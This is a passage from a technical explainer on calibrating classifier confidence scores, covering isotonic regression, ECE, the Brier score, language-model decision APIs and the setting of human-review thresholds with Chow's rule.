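| 0.7 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.90 |

The observed share of correct answers is lower at a score of 0.8 than at 0.7, so the method pools those two rows. Together they have 14 correct answers in 20 cases, and both scores become 0.70. The method can correct any distortion that keeps scores in the right order, but with few calibration cases it also fits chance variation in them. Pooling also creates ties, because different scores get the same calibrated value. A variant, centered isotonic regression, avoids most ties by drawing sloping lines between the middles of the steps.

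With more than two classes, developers can calibrate each class's score separately and rescale the results to add up to 1, but this may change the proposed class. If they need only the top score, they can apply Platt scaling or isotonic regression to that score alone, treating "right" and "wrong" as the two outcomes. This keeps the proposed class the same.

### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

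To check a score, testers group the test cases into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average score with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against score, with one point per bin. Points on the diagonal indicate calibrated scores, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. Lane recommends placing each point at the bin's average score rather than at the middle of the bin, which can mislead if the cases cluster at one end. Error bars also help. The diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin holds, so it needs a bar chart of those counts beside it.

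Suppose a test set has 100 answers. The classifier gave 60 of them a score of 0.95 and got 54 right, which is 90%. It gave the other 40 a score of 0.70 and got 30 right, which is 75%. On a plot of accuracy against score, the first group's point lies 0.05 below the diagonal and the second group's lies 0.05 above it.

The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the share of cases in each bin:

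ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of cases in bin m and n is the total. For the 100 answers, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05.

An ECE as small as 0.05 can matter, depending on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the machine accepts the 60 answers with a score of 0.95. Their scores imply 3 errors, but there are 6. A deployer should therefore check the gap among the accepted cases as well as the average gap over all cases.

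### Where the ECE misleads

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If a tester puts all 100 answers into one bin, the average score is 0.85 and the accuracy is 84%, so the ECE falls from 0.05 to 0.01. The overconfidence in one half of the diagram cancels the underconfidence in the other. Published figures use different bins, so small differences between studies are hard to interpret.

Small samples tend to inflate the ECE. Even if the scores of 0.95 and 0.70 were perfectly calibrated, the accuracy in random samples of 60 and 40 cases would rarely match them exactly. Chance alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.036, so a measured 0.05 is weak evidence of a problem. Lane describes bootstrapping, a common way to estimate how much the ECE varies by chance. Testers repeatedly draw new test sets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and recalculate the ECE each time. This shows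 the spread but does not remove the upward bias.

These two weaknesses can reward an uninformative score. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) considers cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 such cases, a forecaster who states every true probability gets an average ECE of about 0.33 if each distinct value has its own bin, because each bin holds a single case, whose outcome is either 0 or 1. With ten bins, the average is still about 0.10. A forecaster who says 0.5 every time gets about 0.03.

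Errors can also cancel between groups that share a bin. The ECE is 0 for the matte and glossy parts together, but 0.09 when it is calculated separately for each finish and then averaged. Lane describes a grouping diagram for finding such cases, which splits each bin into the two groups with the greatest difference in accuracy and plots both. To make one, a tester needs each case's features as well as its score.

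A score can have a low ECE and still be useless, for example if it is 0.92 for every photograph and the classifier is right on 92% of them. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) uses a similar rain forecast to argue that forecasts also need sharpness, which concerns how much information they carry.

This also happens in real comparisons. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) ranked 21 models on two-class problems with tabular data. The model that ranked best on a measure closely related to the ECE gave every case the same probabilities, which were the class frequencies in its training data.

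### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a forecaster gets the lowest expected score only by stating the true probabilities. Always saying 0.5 therefore gives a worse expected score, unless the true probability is always 0.5.

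To see what the score measures, take a bin in which the stated probability is p and the observed share of correct answers is q. The average squared difference in the bin is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the calibration gap, squared. The second depends only on how mixed the outcomes in the bin are. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the remaining steps, which average over all the bins and give

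Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, so lower is better despite its name. Resolution measures how far the bins' accuracies lie from the overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy multiplied by the overall error rate, so it is the same for every score computed on the same answers.

The table applies this to the 100 answers, comparing the original scores with scores corrected to match the observed shares and with a constant score equal to the overall accuracy.

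| Score | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.95 and 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0054 | 0.1344 | 0.1315 |
| Corrected: 0.90 and 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.0054 | 0.1344 | 0.1290 |
| Always 0.84 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1344 | 0.1344 |

The constant score ties for the best ECE but has the worst Brier score, behind even the uncorrected original, because it is the same for safer and riskier answers.

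The Brier score is only a partial remedy. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) criticizes the common practice of reporting only the total, which combines calibration with resolution, the ability to separate cases. A poorly calibrated confidence score with high resolution can therefore get a better total than a well-calibrated one with low resolution. The total also depends heavily on how often the classifier is right. If 99% of its answers are correct, a constant confidence score of 0.99 has a Brier score of about 0.01, which looks excellent. Testers should therefore report the parts separately and compare totals only on the same cases.

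Comparing one classifier's Brier score before and after a correction avoids much of this trouble. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison. The correction uses only the classifier's output, so it cannot add information about the cases. Apart from sampling noise, any fall in the Brier score must therefore come from better calibration. If the correction destroys useful distinctions between cases, that loss also counts in the Brier score.

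#### Newer measures

Lu and colleagues propose squaring the total gap in each bin instead of taking its absolute value. For top scores they also add a small term for wrong answers. With these changes, a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the true probabilities, whatever the number of bins. The researchers tested the measures on networks that classify CIFAR-100 photographs, saved at many stages of training. Changing the number of bins could reverse the ranking under the usual measure, so that better classifiers appeared worse calibrated, but the order stayed stable under the new measures. The theory assumes that the scores are already nearly calibrated, which was true of these networks after temperature scaling.

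Other work measures calibration without bins. An ECE computed without bins can jump after a tiny change in the scores. Suppose a classifier is always right on half the cases and always wrong on the rest, and gives every case a score of 0.5. The ECE is 0. If the scores move to 0.501 for the right answers and 0.499 for the wrong ones, the ECE rises to 0.499. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, describe an alternative called the distance to calibration, which is roughly the smallest average change that would make the scores perfectly calibrated. In this example the distance is 0.001. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) explains that a related quantity, the smooth calibration error, gives both a lower and an upper bound on that distance.

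The ECE is still the most common measure of calibration. A certifier can reasonably ask for the reliability diagram, the number of cases in each bin and the Brier score alongside it.

### How well calibrated classifiers are

Research from 2005 had found that neural networks were well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues made calibration a major topic in machine learning in 2017, when they showed that the larger networks of that time were poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a small network of an old design had an ECE of 4.85%, while a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%. The larger network was more accurate but far too confident. Temperature scaling cut its ECE to 1.26%, and isotonic regression cut it to 4.99%. Matrix scaling, which fits thousands of parameters, raised it to 25.49%.

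It is no longer safe to assume that modern networks are overconfident, though that finding made this a rule of thumb. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The three newer designs were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094. An older design, the Vision Transformer, was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE, at 0.016 compared with 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. An uncorrected ECE is therefore a poor reason to choose one network over another, since fitting a single number, the temperature, may remove most of it.

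The pattern did not hold on four sets of medical images, where ConvNeXt and an older convolutional network were better calibrated and more accurate than the transformers. Isotonic regression and a smooth-curve method were the best corrections on ImageNet, but temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable on the medical images. Heavy image corruption could make a corrected score worse than the original, which is a risk when conditions change after deployment.

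Correcting scores may not be worthwhile for tabular data, such as customer records. Berta and colleagues compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. No method consistently beat leaving the scores alone on two-class problems with established tabular models, but corrections helped much more on images. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that Platt scaling improved the log loss in only 49.8% of cases, while beta calibration, a more flexible relative, improved it in 67.1%. Strong models often got worse after correction, although part of the decline may come from holding back training data for the calibration batch.

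Isotonic regression has the most contradictory record.

- *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that predict which telephone customers will leave, found it best for four of five models. The developers had trained these models to give extra weight to the rarer class, which pushed the probabilities into two clusters. Temperature scaling could not repair that.
- Virdee (2026), in *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared the two methods under four conditions within one data set. Temperature scaling slightly improved the Brier score in all four, while isotonic regression helped in some and hurt in others.
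- Berta and colleagues found that smooth corrections generally beat staircases and bins. Methods based on bins often looked good by ECE while making the Brier score worse.

The last result may explain some of the disagreement, because comparing methods by ECE alone will tend to favor binning. Implementation also matters. In the same benchmark, Platt scaling was among the best two-class methods when applied to raw outputs or their equivalent, but on tabular data it could do harm when applied directly to probabilities, as it is in a widely used software library.

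Temperature scaling is a sensible first choice for an image network, and beta calibration for a two-class tabular model. Isotonic regression is worth trying if there are many calibration cases and the reliability diagram has an odd shape. The deployer should also compare the corrected scores with the uncorrected one on the test cases, and keep the uncorrected one if no correction lowers the Brier score.

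### Calibration and coverage in a study of road crashes

*Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (Chhetri, Baitullah and Das, September 2026) shows what calibration adds to a reject option. The researchers used 4,781 Texas crash records that mention dementia, with 3,346 for training, 717 for tuning and 718 for testing. They masked phrases in the police reports that gave the outcome away, such as "were transported". Their models classified each crash as no injury, minor or moderate injury, or severe or fatal injury.

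The reject option uses a model that averages the probabilities of two others, one based on the form fields and one on the officer's narrative. Temperature scaling cut its ECE from 0.089 to 0.033 and its Brier score from 0.535 to 0.520. It changed no predicted classes, so accuracy stayed at 58.4%. With three classes, the Brier score usually adds up the squared differences between predicted probability and outcome for all of them. On that scale, predicting the overall class frequencies for every crash would score about 0.57, so the model does only modestly better than that baseline.

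A low ECE can have little value. In the same test, the best-calibrated model that worked on the masked reports was DistilBERT, a small language model, with an ECE of 0.024, but it was right on only 44.4% of crashes. Always answering "no injury" would have been right on 53.2%.

Chhetri and colleagues then ranked the crashes by calibrated confidence and rejected the least certain ones. The table gives their results, and the numbers of missed severe crashes are calculated from their percentages. Macro-F1 is an average over the three classes that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

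| Coverage | Crashes rejected | Severe crashes among them | Severe crashes accepted but missed | Macro-F1 on accepted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 45 of 73 | 0.522 |
| 90% | 72 | 7 | 41 of 66 | 0.544 |
| 80% | 144 | 16 | 36 of 57 | 0.560 |
| 70% | 215 | 25 | 29 of 48 | 0.573 |

As more crashes are rejected, overall performance on the rest improves steadily, but the model makes its most serious error, missing a severe crash, almost as often. At 70% coverage, it misses 60% of the severe crashes it decides alone, compared with 62% at full coverage. Rejecting 215 crashes removed 16 of the 45 missed severe crashes, and rejecting the same number at random would have removed about 13. The average confidence was 0.622 for right answers and 0.562 for wrong ones, a small difference on which to base a threshold.

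The study reports coverage results only for the calibrated scores, so it does not show whether calibration changed which crashes the model rejected. The results come from a single split of the data. Nobody reviewed the rejected crashes, so the combined error rate of the model and human reviewers is unknown.

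## Scores from language models and decision models

The corrections described so far need labelled cases from the classifier's task. The inspection classifier only sorts parts into three classes, so labelled photographs of parts can show how reliable its scores are. A language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, can answer almost any question posed in words. A company might use the same model to sort customer emails and to check insurance claims for water damage. Each question is a new task with its own population of cases, and usually nobody has calibrated the model's scores on it.

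A supplier can calibrate a general model on a large mixture of questions, but the model's scores can still be wrong for any one task. In the earlier example, the scores were right for the matte and glossy parts together but too high for the glossy ones. The deployer knew about both groups in that case, but the supplier chooses the mixture for a general model, and it may not include the deployer's task.

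Calibration is much easier when the task stays fixed. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a small language model only to judge whether a clinical trial found a significant increase, a significant decrease or no significant difference in a given outcome. A temperature fitted on 654 labelled cases cut the ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.037 to 0.017 on 1,218 test cases. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE above 0.018 in one out of 20 tests of that size, so the remaining gap may be due entirely to chance.

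### Scores from a model that writes text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some suppliers let developers read these probabilities. Spotify Engineering's *Building Confidence* (2024) describes scoring a whole answer by averaging the logarithms of the chosen tokens' probabilities, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36, but the average logarithm corresponds to 0.71 per token.

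Such a score depends on wording as well as content. If a model splits its probability between "sound" and "no defect", each answer gets a low score even though both give the same verdict. Spotify's engineers say that suppliers calculate the score differently and that many do not explain their method. Developers can avoid the wording problem by listing the possible answers as A, B and C and reading only the probabilities of those letters. Li did this with Gemma 4, a general model several times larger than the specialized one. Even after its own calibration on the same task, Gemma had a log loss 0.18 higher than the specialized model's.

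Developers can also ask the model to write down how likely its answer is to be right. This works with any model, including those whose suppliers hide the token probabilities. But the number is generated text, so it may not match the token probabilities or the facts. Almeida (2026) calls such estimates overconfident and inconsistent in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, though he is also launching a competing product there.

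An independent test gave more mixed results. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, asked GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, for the probability that each of 47,611 inputs contained a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text a language model will read. The ECE was 0.221, which is poor, but every other system in the test had a higher one. GPT-5.5 classified 7,163 of the 41,981 attacks as harmless, giving them an average attack probability of only 6%. A temperature fitted on 1,000 other cases improved the log loss from 0.664 to 0.550 but raised the ECE to 0.269, probably because the test inputs differed from the fitting cases.

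Stated probabilities can also be coarse. To catch every attack among the 1,000 fitting cases, the researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.0527 on the corrected scale, which corresponds to a stated probability of almost exactly 1% before correction. At that threshold the system also flagged 98.6% of the harmless inputs. At least one attack had apparently received a stated 1%, and nearly all the harmless inputs had received as much or more.

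A third method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it generates the answers, and count how often they agree. If eight answers out of ten are "sound", the score is 0.8. Ten answers take ten times as much computation as one, and the count is noisy: a model that answers "sound" 80% of the time in the long run can easily do so six times in ten, or all ten times. Agreement shows only that the model is consistent, since it can repeat the same mistake in every answer. The ensemble vote described earlier has the same weakness, but to a lesser degree because it combines separately trained models.

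### The arrival of decision models

A decision model returns probabilities over a supplied list of answers and writes no text. Small models that sort text into labels supplied with the request existed before Jev, but the current wave of products began with it. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), TypeSafe released Jev in early access on 15 September 2026. TypeSafe's founder, Almeida, says on the launch page that every answer comes with calibrated probabilities.

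Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows a recorded request in which Jev answered four questions about a customer's complaint of failed payouts. Jev assigned the complaint to the billing team with a probability of 0.97. It gave 0.89 to "yes" on whether the customer needed a reply that day, 0.66 to "frustrated" as the customer's mood, and 0.93 to "no" on whether the customer wanted a refund.

Larger companies followed within weeks. OpenAI previewed its Decisions API, which developers call from their own programs, on 29 September. It opened a public beta on 6 October and made the API generally available on 22 October, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026). The API runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna model and takes up to 400 questions per request. Microsoft announced Microsoft-Decision-1 on 9 October. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s new model helps AI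 agents judge their next move* (2026) describes it as a small model that returns a calibrated probability for each option, and reports that Microsoft tested it on 36 benchmarks with nearly 150,000 questions. By 12 November, a public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face covered 300 decision models.

### From prompt to probabilities

Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) use a customer service example in *GLiDE* to explain how their decision model works. The context is a note that a parcel arrived damaged, with two photos attached. The question is what the agent should do next, and the listed answers are refund, replace, escalate and ask for more information.

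The software puts all of this into one prompt, labels the answers A to D, and ends the prompt at the point where a language model would write the letter of its answer. The network then processes the prompt once. Its output at the final position is a list of 5,120 numbers, h, and a matrix W turns these into one raw score for each of 255 possible labels:

z = Wh

Only four labels are in use, so the software discards the other 251 scores and applies softmax to the remaining four. In the example, the result is 0.64 for refund, 0.21 for replace, 0.11 for escalate and 0.04 for asking for more information. The rows of W start as copies of the numbers the original language model used to score the same labels as tokens, so before any further training, this kind of decision model is a way of reading the token probabilities of option letters. The developers also changed part of the network so that it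 can use the question when processing the context, and the other answers when processing each answer, whereas an ordinary language model works strictly from left to right.

The probabilities depend on which answers are on the list. If the deployer had left out "refund" and the other raw scores had stayed the same, the probability of "replace" would have risen from 0.21 to 0.58 without any new evidence in its favor. In practice the raw scores would change too, because the list is part of the prompt, but the probabilities would still have to add up to 1. *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026) reports that OpenAI advises including a fallback answer such as "other" for cases that fit none of the categories.

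The order of the answers can also matter, because each has its own letter and position. Allahyar and colleagues shuffled the answers during training to reduce this effect, but it could still occur. In Microsoft's internal tests, Microsoft-Decision 1 changed its decision in 1.3% of cases when testers paraphrased the request or reordered the options, according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft's Nadella Unveils Microsoft-Decision 1, A New AI Model For Fast Decisions*.

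GLiDE answers each question about a context separately, even when several arrive in one request. If exactly one of three warnings must apply, GLiDE can still give two of them a high probability. The deployer has to enforce such a rule in the program or combine the three questions into one with three possible answers. The deployer also has to work out the chance that a whole set of answers is right, which Basware needed for the five fields of an invoice.

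#### Training for probabilities

An ordinary training label records only that A is right. Allahyar and colleagues added a target distribution from other models, known as teachers. A target of 0.70, 0.05, 0.25 and 0 also carries the information that C is plausible and D is not. During training, GLiDE minimizes

loss = 0.3 × (−log p(right answer)) + 0.7 × KL(q‖p)

The first term is the log loss. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities p are from the target distribution q, and is zero when they match. One teacher writes out its reasoning before it answers, and GLiDE learns from the resulting probabilities. The slow reasoning therefore happens only during training, and a GLiDE decision takes about a tenth of a second. The developers attribute GLiDE's calibration to this training and did not fit a temperature afterwards.

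TypeSafe calls its method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, trained most of their models with an open adaptation of it. The adaptation adds random noise to a model's raw scores, rates each noisy version by how well its probabilities fit the known answer, and adjusts the model towards the better-rated versions. Yan and Guo did not train otherwise identical models without this step at the larger sizes, so its contribution to calibration there is unknown.

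Both methods train a model to give sensible probabilities on the tasks its developers collected. GLiDE's training covered more than 500 task families. Testing is needed to find out whether the probabilities are also sensible on a new task.

### GLiDE's results

The Hugging Face ranking tests models on questions that their developers cannot see. On the ranking's calibration sample, GLiDE had an ECE of 2.0%, the lowest among the ten highest-ranked models. Its average confidence was 82.6% and its accuracy was 81.5%. The first three columns of the table come from Allahyar and colleagues. The last column, calculated from the first three, gives the accuracy of the answers added at each step down the table.

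| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy of the answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 56.0% | 97.4% | – |
| 0.8 | 67.9% | 95.0% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 76.1% | 92.0% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 82.9% | 89.5% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 90.8% | 86.2% | 52% |
| None | 100% | 81.5% | 35% |

Out of 1,000 such answers, a threshold of 0.9 accepts 560, of which about 15 are wrong. The other 440 go to people, who would find about 170 errors among them. That is a good result for a general model on questions it has not seen. The last column shows that answers get worse quickly below 0.9, which is partly hidden in the accuracy of all accepted answers. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces that accuracy only from 95.0% to 92.0%, but one in three of the newly accepted answers is wrong.

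These figures are for the ranking's mix of questions. GLiDE's ECE was 1.8% on language tasks, 3.5% on retrieval, 3.9% on tool use, 4.2% on the arts and 7.5% on knowledge. If the error on knowledge questions is mostly overconfidence, as GLiDE's much smaller overall error is, answers to those questions with a score of 0.9 are right closer to 82% of the time. A deployer who handles mostly factual questions may therefore get less than 97.4% accuracy above the threshold.

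Jev 1.14 did worse on the same sample, with an ECE of 8.0% and an average confidence 7.3 points above its accuracy. It gave wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 on 2.65% of all questions, compared with 0.72% for GLiDE. The rival model mammoth-1 had twice GLiDE's ECE but a better (lower) Brier score, 0.238 compared with 0.257, because it answered more of these questions correctly.

### Two tests of Jev

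In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) collected 44 sets of labelled cases in which Jev had to detect a fault in another model's output, such as a claim that the source text does not support. On 31 of the sets, they asked a yes-or-no question built from a standard template. Jev's ECE was 0.047 on the pooled answers from all 31 sets, but the median ECE of the individual sets was 0.168.

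Part of that difference comes from the size of the sets, since small samples inflate the ECE. The researchers calculated that even a perfectly calibrated model would have had a median ECE of 0.074. But in 24 of the 31 sets, the error was larger than chance could easily explain. Jev ranked the cases within a set well, and its main problem was the overall level of its probabilities. Its average probability of a fault differed from the actual share of faulty cases by a median of 12.5 percentage points. It was too high in some sets and too low in others, so the errors partly cancelled in the pooled figure.

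A deployer always works within one set, so 0.168 is the more relevant figure. Most of the sets used labels from an automatic scorer that nobody had checked against human judgments, which could have exaggerated the errors. But Jev's error was also larger than chance would explain on six of the eight sets with validated labels.

Lan and colleagues compared Jev with Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier built to detect prompt injection, on the same 47,611 inputs they used for GPT-5.5. They fitted a temperature for Prompt Guard 2 on 2,000 labelled cases and left Jev's probabilities unchanged. The ECE here compares the stated probability of an attack with the observed share of attacks. The last row is a calculated baseline that assigns every input an attack probability of 88%, the overall share of attacks.

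| Source of the probability | ECE | Brier | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, as supplied | 0.541 | 0.440 | 1.432 |
| Prompt Guard 2, as supplied | 0.821 | 0.817 | 5.064 |
| Prompt Guard 2, after temperature scaling | 0.571 | 0.439 | 1.104 |
| GPT-5.5, stated in text | 0.221 | 0.163 | 0.664 |
| Always 0.88 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.363 |

Jev was far better calibrated than the raw classifier. Compared with the corrected classifier, it had a slightly lower ECE, almost the same Brier score and a higher log loss, which suggests it made more mistakes with high confidence. Training a model for calibrated decisions therefore gave no consistent advantage over correcting an ordinary classifier with one fitted number. The classifier was given 2,000 labelled cases and Jev none, so the comparison does not show how Jev would perform with the same cases. It still reflects the choice many deployers face, because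 the appeal of a decision model is that it needs no labelled cases.

All of the systems had worse Brier scores than the constant, although nobody could have chosen that constant without knowing how many attacks the test contained. Lan and colleagues assembled the mixture deliberately, and no real service is likely to receive 88% attacks. The result therefore shows how scores can fail on an unusual population, but it doesn't estimate Jev's error in normal use. Still, no single figure describes how well calibrated Jev is, because closely related versions of one model had ECEs of 0.047, 0.080, 0.168 and 0.541, depending on the cases and how the testers grouped them.

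### Suggested cut-offs on a new task

Suppliers still suggest thresholds. According to PromptQL's *How Does Jev Handle Governance and Human Review?*, TypeSafe advises deployers to start with automatic action above 0.9 and human review below 0.5. Another supplier, Nyckel, suggests in *Tuning Confidence Thresholds* accepting answers that score at least 0.95 in medical triage, legal review and fraud, 0.90 in content moderation and 0.85 in support ticket routing. Nyckel sensibly sets higher thresholds where mistakes are more serious, but suggesting 0.85 for every support desk assumes that this score means the same thing at each one.

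A deployer also has to know which probability the cut-off applies to. For a yes-or-no question, Jev returns the probability of "yes". In the complaint about payouts, the probability that the customer wanted a refund was 0.07, which is a fairly confident "no". A program that sends everything below 0.5 to a person would still send this answer. If the program instead uses the probability of the chosen answer, no yes-or-no answer falls below the lower cut-off, because the more likely of two answers always has a probability of at least 0.5.

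Some services return yet another number. In an OpenAI example described in *OpenAI lancia Decisions API*, a customer complains of being charged twice, and the billing department gets a probability of 0.95 and a separate confidence index of 0.93. Yan and Guo's software also returns a second number, calculated from the highest probability p and the number of listed answers K:

c = (Kp − 1) / (K − 1)

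The score c is 0 when all the answers are equally likely and 1 when one answer has all the probability. With three or four answers, a probability of 0.95 gives a c of about 0.93, so OpenAI's index may be the same quantity. Yan and Guo warn that c is not the probability of being correct. With two answers, a probability p gives a c of 2p − 1, so a cut-off of 0.9 on c requires a probability of 0.95. The surplus score of van der Waa and colleagues can be misread in the same way.

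GLiDE's results show what TypeSafe's rule would do with a well-calibrated model, if the rule applies to the probability of the chosen answer. Out of 1,000 answers, the system would act on 560, of which about 15 would be wrong, and send 92 to review, of which about 60 would be wrong. The remaining 348 lie between the two cut-offs and contain about 110 errors, well over half of the total. The deployer's decision about this middle group matters more than either cut-off. Letting the system act on these answers would raise the number of errors it acts on from about 15 to about 125, while sending them to people would raise the number of reviews from 92 to 440.

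On a new task, the rule "act above 0.9" doesn't guarantee that 90% of the accepted answers will be right, or show how many cases people will have to review. It can still serve as a cautious starting point, because the order of the scores seems to remain more reliable than their values when the task changes. In the tests by Guo, Deng and colleagues, keeping only the half of Jev's decisions with probabilities furthest from 0.5 raised the median accuracy from 79.3% to 93.3%.

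#### How many labelled cases a repair takes

A few labelled cases can correct a badly placed cut-off. Guo, Deng and colleagues measured Jev's detection by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. With a cut-off of 0.5, the median F1 was 0.706. Choosing the cut-off on ten labelled cases raised it to 0.793, and choosing it on half of each set raised it to 0.822. Most of the gain came from four sets in which Jev ranked the cases well but gave nearly all of them low probabilities. On the sets with validated labels, however, choosing the cut-off on ten cases lowered F1 by 0.025. Trying to correct the probabilities without labels also made the results worse.

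Ten cases are too few even to measure the typical error in average probability. Jev's average was typically off by 12.5 points, but if half the cases are faulty, the observed share in a random sample of ten can easily be off by 31 points. With 100 cases the margin shrinks to about 10 points, which is small enough to notice an error the size of Jev's. A hundred labelled cases, picked at random from the work the system will receive, therefore seem a reasonable minimum before anyone relies on a supplier's cut-off.

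Correcting the probabilities themselves takes several hundred cases, and their source matters more than their number. Li fitted a temperature on 654 cases from one task, which more than halved the ECE on that task. Yan and Guo fitted each model's temperature on 1,993 cases from four domains. This lowered the ECE overall but raised it in some domains, so a deployer in one of those would have been better off without the correction.

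Help Net Security reports that Microsoft likewise tells developers to validate the company's model and their own thresholds on examples representative of the intended use. Snowflake's *Measure, Don't Guess* calls a cut-off arbitrary until someone has measured it on the workload. Its experiment used 300 labelled complaints to choose a cut-off and another 3,000 to test it.

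## Setting the threshold

A deployer can base the threshold on the cost of errors and reviews, the highest error rate it will tolerate among accepted cases, or the number of cases its operators can review. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) analyses all three, which it calls the cost-based, bounded-improvement and bounded-abstention models.

### Three starting points

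| Starting point | What the deployer states | What the calculation requires | What is left to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | The cost of an error and of a review | A calibrated probability for each case | Workload and error rate |
| Maximum selective risk | For example, 2% | Labelled test cases | Workload |
| Review capacity | For example, 300 cases in 1,000 | Scores of typical cases, without labels | Error rate |

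In the test of the inspection system, a threshold of 0.9 left 14 errors among 700 accepted photographs and sent 300 to the operator. A deployer who tolerates a selective risk of 2% would therefore choose 0.9, and so would one whose operators can review 300 photographs in every 1,000. Neither has to weigh errors against reviews on a common scale. Franc and colleagues note that this helps when the two are measured in different units, such as harm to a patient and minutes of a doctor's time.

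Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy in all three models is to accept cases whose expected loss is below a cut-off and reject those above it. Only the cut-off differs between models. In the second and third models, the score therefore only has to put the cases in the right order.

Because the form is the same, a threshold chosen in one way can be translated into the terms of the others. Of the four settings tested on the inspection system (no threshold, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.98), 0.9 has the lowest total cost if the operator is always right and an error costs between about 6.5 and 20 times as much as a review. A deployer who picks a 2% limit because it sounds strict has implicitly assumed a cost ratio in that range. If a missed crack costs as much as 500 reviews, 2% is far too lenient.

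A maximum selective risk also limits only the average error rate among accepted cases, so very safe cases can offset doubtful ones. At a threshold of 0.9 the selective risk is 2%, but the 200 photographs that scored between 0.9 and 0.98 contained 10 errors, a rate of 5%. Parts just above the threshold are therefore more likely to be misclassified than the 2% average suggests.

A threshold based on capacity is the easiest to set but gives the least protection. The deployer only has to find the score below which 30% of typical photographs fall. But if a lamp fails and 500 of the day's 1,000 photographs score below 0.9, a system that always sends the operator the 300 lowest-scoring photographs will let the other 200 doubtful ones pass without review.

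Tied scores cause a smaller problem. If 250 photographs score below 0.88 and another 100 score exactly 0.88, no threshold rejects exactly 300. The optimal strategy in Franc and colleagues' proof then accepts half of the tied cases at random. Most deployers would probably rather review a few more or a few fewer cases than explain why the system treated two identical scores differently.

### Chow's rule

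The rule for costs comes from C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose an accepted error costs €100, a review costs €5, and the reviewer is always right. If the classifier's answer has a probability p of being correct, accepting it costs (1 − p) × €100 on average, and rejecting it costs €5. Accepting is at least as cheap when

(1 − p) × 100 ≤ 5, which means p ≥ 0.95

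With Cₑ for the cost of an error and Cᵣ for the cost of a review, the general rule is to accept when

p ≥ 1 − Cᵣ/Cₑ

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the cost of an error and the cost of a review. A deployer can therefore decide how many reviews it would pay for to prevent one error, without estimating either cost in euros. An answer of 10 gives a threshold of 0.90, 20 gives 0.95 (as in the earlier example of a €20 error and a €1 review), and 100 gives 0.99. In a problem with two classes, the more likely class always has a probability of at least 0.5, so if a review costs more than half as much as an error, the rule never rejects anything.

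Few organisations know these costs precisely, so it makes sense to work out the consequences of several cost ratios. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), for example, reports the total cost, the share of cases rejected and the error rate on the accepted cases for a range of rejection costs.

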